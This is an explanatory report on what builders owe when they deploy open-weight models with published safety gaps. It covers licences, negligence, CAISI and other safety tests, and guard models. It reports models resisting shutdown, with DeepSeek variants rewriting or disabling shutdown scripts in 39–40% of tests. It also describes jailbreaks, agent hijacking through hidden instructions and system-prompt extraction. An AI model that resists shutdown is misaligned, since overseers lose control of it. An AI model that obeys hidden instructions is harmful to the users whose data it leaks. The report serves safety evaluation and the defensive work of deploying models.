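# What application builders owe when they deploy open AI models with known safety gaps

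## Who does what when an app runs on an open model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns one text into another. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The standard definition of open source also requires a training-data recipe, and none of the sixteen notable releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. A company can test an open-weight model as much as it likes, but it usually cannot look up what data the model was trained on.

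A model developer is the organisation that trained and released a model. A builder puts someone else's model into its own application and offers that application to users. Developers, government bodies or researchers have already published safety weaknesses in many open-weight models, so a builder can read about them before writing any code. What the builder has to add before releasing the application to the public, and who pays compensation if someone is hurt anyway, both depend a good deal on what each organisation controlled.

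Apps that run on open models are common, though estimates of how common vary widely. The most direct evidence is a May 2026 survey by the research firm SlashData and Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. In SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of these developers used open models and 71% used closed ones (half used both). Of the open-model users, 51% had an open model in production, while 63% of the closed-model users had a closed one in production. That means about 40% of all the developers surveyed had an open model in a live product, and about 45% had a closed one.

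Traffic figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. They count tokens, the word fragments that models read and write:

| Where measured | Open-weight share of tokens or usage | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, a marketplace for many models | 31% in early December 2025, 78% in late November 2026 | about a quarter |
| Vercel's gateway for app developers | 56% in August 2026 | 14% |
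| Databricks' gateway for companies | 7.3% in July 2026, 30.9% in November | not given |
| Menlo Ventures' study of enterprises | 11% in 2025, 19% in 2026 | 4% |

The rows come, in order, from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) and Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, and Databricks counts only models it hosts. Tokens are also a poor proxy for products, because one busy coding agent can use more tokens than many chatbots. Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November, and their average request in October was about 24 times as long as a human's. As late as August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models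 amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) described these models as "far from the norm" in enterprise AI. Even so, every series above with two dates rises steeply.

### One message, step by step

In an invented example, a gym chain offers a coaching app built on an open-weight model, and a member asks the app how to lose ten kilos in three weeks.

The member asks the question through an interface that the gym designed. The gym decided who can open an account, whether to ask for an age, and what warnings to show. The member chooses the words and can lie about their age. The app then adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions the builder gives the model before any user message. Here it might tell the model to stick to fitness and to refer anyone with signs of an eating disorder to a doctor. Because the system prompt is only more text for the model to read, nothing guarantees that the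 model will follow it, though models mostly do.

The input filter comes next and checks what the user sends. It can be a word list or a guard model, which is a separate AI model that classifies messages as allowed or disallowed. The app has an input filter only if the gym installed or rented one.

Then the model produces a reply. This is the only step the model developer influences, and only through the training it has already done, including any training to refuse dangerous requests. The gym may have changed the effects of that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. If the gym has an output filter, the filter checks the reply before the member sees it. If someone has set up a log, the app then records the exchange. Without a log, the gym may never learn that its app has been recommending starvation diets.

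If the app can also search the web or book classes, it sends web pages and the results of the model's actions back to the model. The model therefore also receives text that neither the gym nor the member wrote.

An open model often runs on a hosting company's computers. OpenRouter counted 131 such providers, up from 78 a year earlier. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* points out that companies can increasingly buy open-weight models as managed services, so the contrast between a closed model behind an API and an open one in the company's own data centre is becoming less useful. The host's responsibility is hard to define because it can keep logs and cut off a customer, but it did not train the model and does not design the app. Databricks, which hosts models from several developers, tells its customers that they are responsible for complying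 with each model's licence and use policy.

| Step | Open-weight model | Closed model rented from its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Builder | Builder |
| System prompt | Builder | Builder, within the developer's rules |
| Input and output filters | Builder, or a host that offers them | Builder, plus the developer's own |
| Model | Developer trained it; builder or host runs it and can alter it | Developer trains, runs and updates it |
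| Log | Builder, perhaps host | Builder and developer |
| Cutting off a customer | Host, if there is one | Developer |

### What does not come with the download

A builder that rents a closed model through an API, a connection over which its software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, also gets safeguards that the developer runs. The developer can update its safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds checks on who the customers are. A builder that downloads a model's weights gets the refusal training contained in them but has to find or make the other safeguards itself.

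Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, but went back to the earlier version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. OpenAI can publish a better version, but each builder has to notice it, test it and swap it in.

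The developer might not hear about a problem either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial substitutes, such as fingerprinting models so that a developer can trace a modified version back to its source, or inferring misuse of open models from abuse seen on comparable closed ones. These methods might reveal a broad class of misuse, but no one would learn from them that one gym's app gives bad advice.

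A model's openness does not justify leaving filters out of an app, and if anything it is the reason to include them. Casper and colleagues write that users can trivially disable filters that sit outside the model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the safeguards of open-weight models are much easier to remove, but both are about people who hold the weights. The gym's members see only a chat window, so they can't switch off the gym's output filter any more than they could switch off OpenAI's.

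The builder holds the weights, and can make a model less safe without meaning to. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company that modifies a model may know too little about it to spot the risks it has added, while the original developer cannot predict every modification. Someone else may also have already modified the copy a builder downloads. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, recently counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen alone. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of the text models in circulation were fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A builder can learn little about these versions from a published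 test of the original model.

Downloading a model has one safety advantage. The builder's copy changes only when the builder changes it, so the builder can test exactly what it will ship.

### Kinds of documented gap

A documented gap is a safety weakness in a model that its developer, a government body or researchers have publicly reported. These gaps can be quite different, and a fix for one may have no effect on another.

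Some models comply with plainly worded harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon or a fraud. Others refuse those but comply with a jailbreak, a message written to get around a model's safety training. A builder therefore needs to know whether testers tried plain requests, jailbreaks or both. In both cases the user wants the harmful output, and the person harmed is often someone else.

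In agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them against the user's interests. A filter on the user's messages will miss the attack because those messages are harmless. The weakness matters a great deal in an app that reads outside material and can take actions, but hardly at all in one that only chats.

A model can make false statements even when no one is attacking it. Filters that look for forbidden topics do little to catch them, since a wrong dose of a medicine looks just like a right one. The builder has to check answers against a reliable source or keep the app off the subject. Bias is even harder to see. If a model rates job applicants differently by sex or origin, each rating may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

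Unlike the rest, unsuitability for children depends on the audience. A frank answer about sex or dieting may be fine for an adult but harmful to a twelve-year-old. The model developer doesn't know who will use the gym's app, but the gym does or could find out.

### What the licences settle

The licence that comes with every download sets out part of the division of responsibility. *The MIT License*, in the Open Source Initiative's copy, lets anyone use the software "without restriction" but provides it "as is". The authors give no warranty of any kind and accept no liability for any claim or damages.

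The Apache License 2.0 (2004), which Google reproduces on its site for the Gemma models, is longer and more exact. It makes the recipient "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work". Contributors are not liable to the recipient ("You") for damages unless the law requires otherwise, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A builder that offers its own customers a warranty is solely responsible for it and must protect the contributors from any resulting claims. The copyright permission is also irrevocable, so a developer that regrets releasing a model under Apache has no legal means of recalling it, and it has no technical means either.

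Neither text limits what the model may be used for, but custom licences often do. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) has a similar "as is" clause, but it also requires the builder to follow a separate use policy. If the builder breaches the agreement, Meta can terminate it, and the builder must then delete the model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union, but lets Europeans use products that others build on them. It is doubtful how much these restrictions protect anyone, because Meta cannot see what happens on a builder's servers. It would have to learn of a breach some other way and then choose to enforce the terms.

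A licence cannot bind people who never accepted it. Suppose the gym's app persuades a member's teenage son to go on a dangerous fast. The son never accepted the MIT, Apache or Llama terms, so their disclaimers do not remove any claim he has against the gym or the model developer. Meta evidently expected such claims, because the Llama agreement requires the builder to indemnify Meta, that is, to cover its losses, against third-party claims arising from the builder's use of the model. This requirement sits in a clause on intellectual property, so a builder might argue that it covers only intellectual property claims. Under all three licences, if the gym has to compensate the son, it will struggle to recover the money from the developer.

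### Four routes to liability

A regulator can penalize a company for breaking a statute, or order its product off the market, often even if nobody was hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, a company's duties depend on its role, mainly on whether it puts an AI system on the market under its own name or only uses one in its work.

Contract is the narrowest route. A customer can sue over a broken promise, whether the builder made it in its terms of service or the law implies it as part of the sale. But generally only the parties to the contract can sue on it, so this route doesn't help the teenage son.

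Under strict liability, a company can be liable for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. With AI apps, much of the argument is over whether software counts as a product and which company counts as its maker.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Courts ask what the company could have foreseen and what a careful company would have done about it. How this applies to AI supply chains is unsettled, and Williams and colleagues list clarifying it among the options for policymakers, at least for companies that modify models. But a documented gap probably matters most in negligence claims, since a builder will find it hard to call a harm unforeseeable when a published test report described the weakness behind it.

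## What published tests tell a builder: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek and Kimi

Whether a builder could have foreseen a harm depends partly on what testers had already published about its model and how closely their findings match that harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has reported on several Chinese open-weight models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most useful of these reports for a builder because CAISI ran the model much as a builder would.

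The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends and no added filters. They also ran two other Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without added filters. For comparison, they used closed US models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, with the filters that ordinary customers get. A builder choosing between an open model and a closed one faces this same difference in filters, though the comparison may seem unfair to GLM-5.2.

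### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each a single message with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and its replies tended to contain less relevant detail than they had without the jailbreak. (A jailbreak can make a model more willing and less useful at the same time, so CAISI scored both.)

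GLM-5.2 stopped refusing when requests stated no harmful purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark in which a model receives a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and has to build a working attack on it. GLM-5.2 had up to 300 turns per task and never refused. The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*: GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber tasks and none of its biology tasks, which concerned knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

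A builder would conclude from the 30 requests alone that GLM-5.2 refuses to help hackers, but from SaferAI's tests alone that it refuses nothing. The most likely explanation is that the model reacts more to openly malicious wording than to the task itself.

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

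The most encouraging results were on agent hijacking. CAISI put each model in a simulated office, hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and checked whether the model carried them out. It used 31 publicly available attacks and four malicious tasks. For each model, it picked the strongest attack on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on another. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated system that devised new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, which may be why CAISI calls GLM-5.2 only "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated.

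Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards or agent security, so a builder relying on its figures would have had no data on either.

### Earlier and later tests

CAISI's September 2025 results for DeepSeek were much worse. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four US ones. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. In tests of one kind of hijacking, the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than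 US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. One of the US models, gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so CAISI was not simply comparing open models with closed ones.

Some government evaluations of AI models don't test safety. In late 2025 CAISI measured the capabilities and political censorship of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026) measured the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Neither evaluation covered safeguards, so a builder can't take the lack of safety problems in CAISI's report on V4 Pro as evidence that the model was safe.

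The test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 falls in between. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran it with CAISI, mainly to measure the model's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Their one finding on safeguards was that these did not stop the model from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

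Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives more recent results from outside government. Concordia, a Beijing safety consultancy, tested the August version of V4 Pro with and without added guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work but had no say over the findings. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk. In tests where the model faced being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A builder who downloads the weights instead of renting guarded access gives up roughly this much protection.

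| Model | Tester and date | Capabilities | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | NIST, September 2025 | Yes | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hijacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI, December 2025 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April version | CAISI, May 2026 | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Yes | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | One finding, on cyber |
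| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | Concordia AI, November 2026 | Yes, in five risk areas | Jailbreaks, with and without guardrails |

### Reading a report with one app in mind

If the gym chain with the coaching app is considering GLM-5.2, it should first check whether it would be running the same version that CAISI tested. CAISI used a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, apparently the one Z.ai serves. If the gym's host compresses the model further, or the gym fine-tunes it on old coaching chats, the results may no longer hold. CAISI also warns that tests run through Z.ai's service, or another host's, might come out differently, especially on safeguards.

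Next the gym should compare the tests with what its app does. The exploit results matter little for an app that can't run code, although a stranger could still use the chat window to learn hacking for free. The hijacking results matter if the app reads members' emails or calendars. They are only a rough guide for an app that reads web pages, because CAISI hid its attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents.

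CAISI tested safeguards for cyberattacks and biology. It did not test whether GLM-5.2 recommends starvation diets, invents medical facts or talks to a twelve-year-old as if to an adult. The gym has to test for these harms itself, because they are the ones it should worry about most.

It would also have to test whole conversations. CAISI's 30 cyber requests were single messages, while a member might talk to a coaching app for weeks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models against both single-message attacks and attacks spread over several messages, and found weaknesses in all eight.

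R1-0528's 94% is the share of malicious requests the model answered when someone used a jailbreak, not the share of all conversations that go wrong. It doesn't measure how many users will try a jailbreak. To estimate that, a builder needs to know its users or have a log.

A low rate is also less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt in the login-code test were independent, which is unrealistic, an attacker would have a 90% chance of at least one success after five attempts against the 37% model and after 57 against the 4% models. The lower rate is still a real improvement, particularly if someone is watching for repeated attacks.

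A builder with only the ten exploit tasks to go on should not take GLM-5.2's zero refusals as proof that it never refuses. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten in a row without refusing about 6% of the time. SaferAI's separate result, however, makes luck an unlikely explanation for GLM-5.2's zero refusals.

Rates from different reports don't compare well either. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint test with UK AISI, published the same month. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift a rate far more. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that when the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI warned DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, the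 rate fell to 2%. A builder writes its own system prompt, so the rate in its application could be close to either figure. Fangcun and Concordia add that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so they might behave differently in ordinary use.

Finally, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal training. The gym's members don't hold the weights, so the gym can still use the report to learn how the model behaves without added filters and decide which filters to look for.

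### From publication to foreseeability

A negligence claim requires proof that the builder could have foreseen the harm. The claimant can show that the builder knew of the weakness, perhaps from an email in which an engineer shared the test report, or argue that it should have known. A published test supports the second argument because it is a dated public document that names the model and the weakness. Without one, the claimant would have to rely largely on experts to explain what such models were generally known to do. The DeepSeek announcement also lists application developers among those whom the models' shortcomings may put at risk.

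If a builder's GLM-5.2 app helped someone write an exploit in late June 2026, the builder could fairly point out that CAISI had not yet published anything about the model, but by August that would be a poor excuse.

The match between the finding and the harm also matters. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone predicted the exact sequence of events. If an email assistant built on R1-0528 follows hidden instructions and leaks a customer's password, the 2025 findings fit almost exactly, because CAISI's hijacked agents did the same in simulation. If the gym's app persuades a member's teenage son to go on a dangerous fast, the GLM-5.2 assessment hardly helps him, and he would need other evidence, such as earlier incidents with similar apps. This analysis applies ordinary negligence rules rather than a ruling about a model evaluation, and a court might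 require a closer match or accept a looser one.

Besides showing that the harm was foreseeable, the claimant has to show that a careful builder would have addressed the weakness and that doing so would probably have prevented the harm. Concordia's comparison of guarded and unguarded models could help the claimant show these last two points. A report can also help the builder. If the gym chose GLM-5.2 because no public attack had hijacked it, and recorded that reason, the gym has evidence that it chose the model carefully.

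A cynical builder might decide not to read any reports, so that nobody could prove it knew. That protects it only against the claim of actual knowledge. It does nothing about the claim that it should have known, and a decision not to look would make a bad impression if it came out. (EU product liability has a separate defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, with its own test.)

### "We could not have known"

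A builder can keep up with the published tests because it needs to follow only the models it ships, usually one or two, and can skim whatever has nothing to do with its app. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, drew at least four assessments in about six weeks, but even four reports take a day at most to read. CAISI published one on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports a second, done for Anthropic. The security firm Irregular did the third, covered in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published the fourth, on the model's ability to write attack code, on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

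CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 remains accurate for any builder still using that version, because a downloaded copy stays as it was when CAISI tested the model. Newer versions can appear quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after CAISI published its GLM-5.2 findings. A newer version can even make an old report more important. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that Concordia found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than April's, which matters to a builder that never upgraded. The attacks used in tests do go out of date, because people keep inventing new ones, so an old success rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

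The charge that politics colours these tests has some substance. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and the same announcement discusses Communist Party narratives alongside password theft. Commercial interests also play a part. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer sells a competing model, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

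Still, the findings are hard to dismiss as propaganda. Two Chinese groups, Concordia and Fangcun, also found safety gaps in DeepSeek's models, and CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with resisting hijacking. The politics probably affect which models CAISI tests more than what it finds. The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, so a builder using an American open-weight model shouldn't take the lack of a similar report as a good sign.

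A small builder may never see the published tests. CAISI's assessment is 21 pages of technical English on a government website, and two people making an app in their spare time are unlikely to read it. But the general and trade press have also covered the risks. CBS News published *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* on 1 October 2026, and Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reported Concordia's results to French companies that host models themselves. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* said that organisations running GLM-5.2 were now responsible for logging, monitoring and adversarial testing.

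Under negligence law, a company is generally judged by what a reasonable company would have found out, not by what it happened to read. A court may expect less research from two hobbyists than from a hospital supplier, but searching for a model's name together with "safety evaluation" takes only a few minutes. Safety information may soon be even quicker to find for DeepSeek's models. Under a policy published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will retest each model without its external guardrails before releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will then list the risks it evaluated and its reasons for the release in the model card, the document a developer publishes to describe a model. Builders already consult model cards to get a model running, so one who uses a future DeepSeek model will struggle to argue that the warnings were hard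 to find.

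## Adding the missing safeguards: a support chatbot on gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two text-only open-weight models released that August, says that developers and companies will in some contexts have to add safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's own services. Those protections don't come with the downloaded models. The card doesn't list them, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), published that October with a new guard model, describes some. On subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content and a slower reasoning model reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

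Newer open models come with similar advice. On 10 August 2026, Meta launched the Muse Glimmer models, which are small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends deploying the model only as part of a system with additional guardrails. It also asks developers to run their own safety tests for their application and languages, and to consider having a person confirm irreversible actions. Anyone who deploys the model where under-18s may use it is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them.

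Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card is milder, only encouraging developers to add content safeguards that suit their product and to monitor continuously for bias, for example through human review. Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations", but the card gives no figures.

This advice is general, and most of the work is deciding which safeguards an app needs and how well they must perform.

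### Limiting what the bot can do

Suppose a retailer of clothes and household goods wants a support chatbot built on gpt-oss-120b to answer product questions, look up orders and start returns. The retailer is invented, but the test results below are real.

Much of the chatbot's safety can come from ordinary software. To look up an order, the model has to call the retailer's own code, which can return only orders that belong to the logged-in customer. The code can also cap refunds at £50 and pass larger requests to an employee. These limits hold whatever anyone types, because the model can't change the code.

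They are also the best defence against agent hijacking. The bot reads product reviews and customers' emails, and a stranger can hide instructions in either. When Meta ran a benchmark of such attacks, they succeeded 25.6% of the time against Gemma 4 31B, 28.4% against Muse Glimmer and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Those rates would be alarming for a bot that can change delivery addresses, but a successful attack achieves very little if the bot can only read out the status of the customer's own order.

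The model's ordinary mistakes are another reason for limits. On τ-Bench Retail, a benchmark that simulates retail customer service and gives the model functions to call, gpt-oss-120b succeeded at 67.8% of tasks on its highest reasoning setting and 49.4% on its lowest. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 54.8% and 35.0%. A retailer that picks the small model on the low setting to save money should expect it to fail at most requests of this kind.

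The retailer can also limit topics. It's much easier to list what a support chatbot should discuss than everything it shouldn't, so the retailer can use a classifier to check whether each message concerns products, orders or returns, and send a fixed reply to the rest. This stops most people who want free help with malware or fraud, but it doesn't catch dangerous questions that are on topic, such as whether two cleaning products are safe to mix.

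Age limits are a weaker safeguard. The retailer could restrict the chat to adults, but it would usually have to trust users to give their real age, and some of its customers are teenagers. It is simpler to make every reply suitable for a twelve-year-old. A chatbot that handles returns can do this and stay just as useful, but a companion app that sells intimate conversation can't.

### What the system prompt can do

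The system prompt describes the bot's job and tone, and includes instructions to send safety and medical questions to staff. The prompt works fairly well with ordinary customers, but it is a poor defence against anyone trying to override it, especially on gpt-oss.

OpenAI tested this with a system message that forbade the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user message that tried to make the model say it anyway. gpt-oss-120b obeyed the system message in 78.0% of tests and gpt-oss-20b in 63.9%, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models. Yet gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that a developer may be less able to stop jailbreaks through the system message on gpt-oss than OpenAI is on o4-mini. Users also extracted the exact system message from gpt-oss-120b in about 17% of tests, so the retailer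 shouldn't put a staff discount code in it.

No instruction will stop the model from making false statements either. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b gave a wrong answer 78% of the time without web access, and gpt-oss-20b did so 91% of the time. The questions are hard and unrelated to returns, but these error rates suggest that a builder should rely very little on the model's memory. The app should fetch the current returns policy and product data and give them to the model with each question. The model can still misread them, so it also makes sense to link each answer to the page it came from.

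### How a guard model works

Most guard models are themselves language models. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes a typical one. The app sends the guard model a user's message or the main model's reply, and it generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". If the text is unsafe, it also lists which of 14 hazard categories apply. One category includes statements that dangerous activities or objects are safe, so Llama Guard 4 might catch a bad answer about mixing cleaning products. No category covers a chatbot promising a refund that the retailer never offered.

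For that, the retailer needs a guard model that accepts custom rules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the content to check, then returns a conclusion and its reasoning. The retailer can write a policy against invented refund promises and revise it the next day without retraining anything. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, a 2026 guard model built on Google's Gemma 3, also accepts custom policies. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) describes Google's own family of guard models, ShieldGemma for text and ShieldGemma 2 for images.

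An input filter can block a harmful message before it reaches the model. An output filter checks the model's reply instead, so a customer who asks an alarming question can still receive a sensible answer. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also led to more refusals. Neither kind of filter can do much about bias.

The developers' own measurements are less impressive than a builder might hope:

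| Guard model | Test | Harmful content caught | Harmless content wrongly flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 4 | One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | not given | not given | 82.9% |
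| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | ToxicChat | not given | not given | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | not given | not given | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | ToxicChat | not given | not given | 79.9% |

The F1 score combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are correct. The Llama Guard figures are for output filtering on Meta's in-house test set, and the others come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The two companies used different tests, so the table can't show which guard model is better.

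Llama Guard 4 flags less content, both harmful and harmless, in the seven other languages than in English. A low flag rate in the retailer's Spanish chats therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Spanish-speaking customers send fewer harmful messages.

OpenAI also gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model got every one right. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. For example, a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. It is therefore useful to test each policy separately.

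Neither company's document has separate accuracy figures for long conversations, though length seems to matter a lot for the main model. gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe replies to non-violent illicit requests in OpenAI's standard test, but it gave them 31% of the time in a harder test made up largely of long conversations. Some of that gap is due to harder requests, but a filter that reads one message at a time can't detect harm that builds up over twenty messages. The retailer should therefore sometimes run the whole chat through the guard model, which gpt-oss-safeguard allows.

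OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to run on everything, though it gives no timings. OpenAI screens content with faster classifiers first, and sometimes runs the gpt-oss-safeguard check in the background while the user carries on. The retailer could run the check in the background for product questions, but it should finish checking before it pays a refund. It may also get better results by training its own classifier, since OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

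These filters need fairly modest hardware. Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor, and gpt-oss-20b, the basis of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, can run with 16 GB of memory. Even a small builder would have trouble arguing that it couldn't afford a filter. But a European retailer should check Llama Guard's licence before using it. Meta distributes it under the Llama 4 terms, which exclude EU companies from using multimodal Llama 4 models, and this exclusion appears to cover Llama Guard 4 because it handles images.

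### A million messages a day

Error rates that look small can produce many errors. Suppose the retailer's bot receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The input filter catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, a better record than Llama Guard 4's on English text.

The filter stops 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages. It also flags 2% of the 999,000 harmless messages, or 19,980, so only about 4% of its 20,880 flags are right. Most flags are wrong because harmless messages are so much more common that even a small share of them outnumbers the harmful ones. With Llama Guard 4's English rates of 69% and 11%, the filter would catch 690 harmful messages and wrongly flag 109,890 harmless ones, so only 0.6% of flags would be right.

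Because a flag is wrong 96% of the time, the retailer should not close a customer's account over one. A fixed reply or an offer to talk to a person does little harm if the flag is wrong. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If they were independent, a harmless customer who sent ten messages would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

Staff can't review all the flags. At a minute each, 20,880 flags would take 348 hours a day, the work of more than 40 people. A slower reasoning model could review them first, as OpenAI does. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, staff would see 1,809 flags, about 45% of them correct. The reasoning model would also dismiss 90 harmful messages that the first filter had caught.

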